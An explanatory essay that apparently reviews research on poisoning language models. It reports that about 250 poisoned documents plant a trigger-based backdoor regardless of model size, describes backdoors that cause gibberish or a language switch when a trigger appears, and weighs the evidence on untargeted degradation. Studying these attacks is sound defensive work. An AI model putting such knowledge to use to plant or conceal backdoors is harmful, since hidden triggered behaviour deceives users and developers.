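A much-cited result on language models seems to show that a tiny amount of poison is enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

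The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack did not work with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of a finished model, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, even when the clean data increased a hundredfold.

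But this attack is a backdoor, so the poisoned models produce gibberish only when a particular trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing text generated with and without the trigger, and their definition of the attack requires the model to keep its ordinary abilities. They tested those abilities on a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a related backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned model's accuracy differed from the original's by at most one percentage point, and on some it was slightly higher. The experiments therefore did not test whether 250 documents could make a model worse in general.

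Souly and colleagues' attack depends on a trigger, but they call it a "denial-of-service" attack, which sounds as if it makes the model less useful to everyone. They took the attack from 2024 work by Yiming Zhang and others, who poisoned 0.1% of the training data, and by their account that version also depends on a trigger. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of English and French models whose developers planted harmless poison for other researchers to study. The poison that makes these models switch language also needs a trigger, which consists of three Latin words.

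The gradient argument suggests why a backdoor might need only a fixed number of examples. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so extra clean text does little to make the model unlearn its response to it, although Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened their backdoor. Lowering a model's general ability is harder, because the poison must counteract what the model learns from all the clean text. Results from small image models are consistent with this. Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks on handwritten digits became less effective as the training set grew, even though the share of poison stayed at 3%. To stay as effective, the attacks would need the number of poisoned examples to grow faster than the dataset.

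There is little direct evidence on poisoning that lowers a language model's general ability without a trigger. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count normal performance on clean inputs as one measure of a successful attack. They allow for attacks without a trigger, but these still target a chosen set of inputs, such as all questions about politics. For poisoning that degrades overall performance, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) cites only label-flipping work from 2012 and 2021.

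The closest measurement for language models uses random noise. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that when 5% of the training text was random, the model's next-token prediction loss rose by only 0.2%, and that training did not collapse even at 20%. That 5% is about 30,000 times the share that was enough to plant the backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model. Random text is a weak test of what a poisoner could do, because nobody chose it to cause harm, and the same paper notes that long training on low-quality or synthetic text usually does make models worse. An optimised poison might do more damage than noise, but no experiment appears to have tested this on language models.
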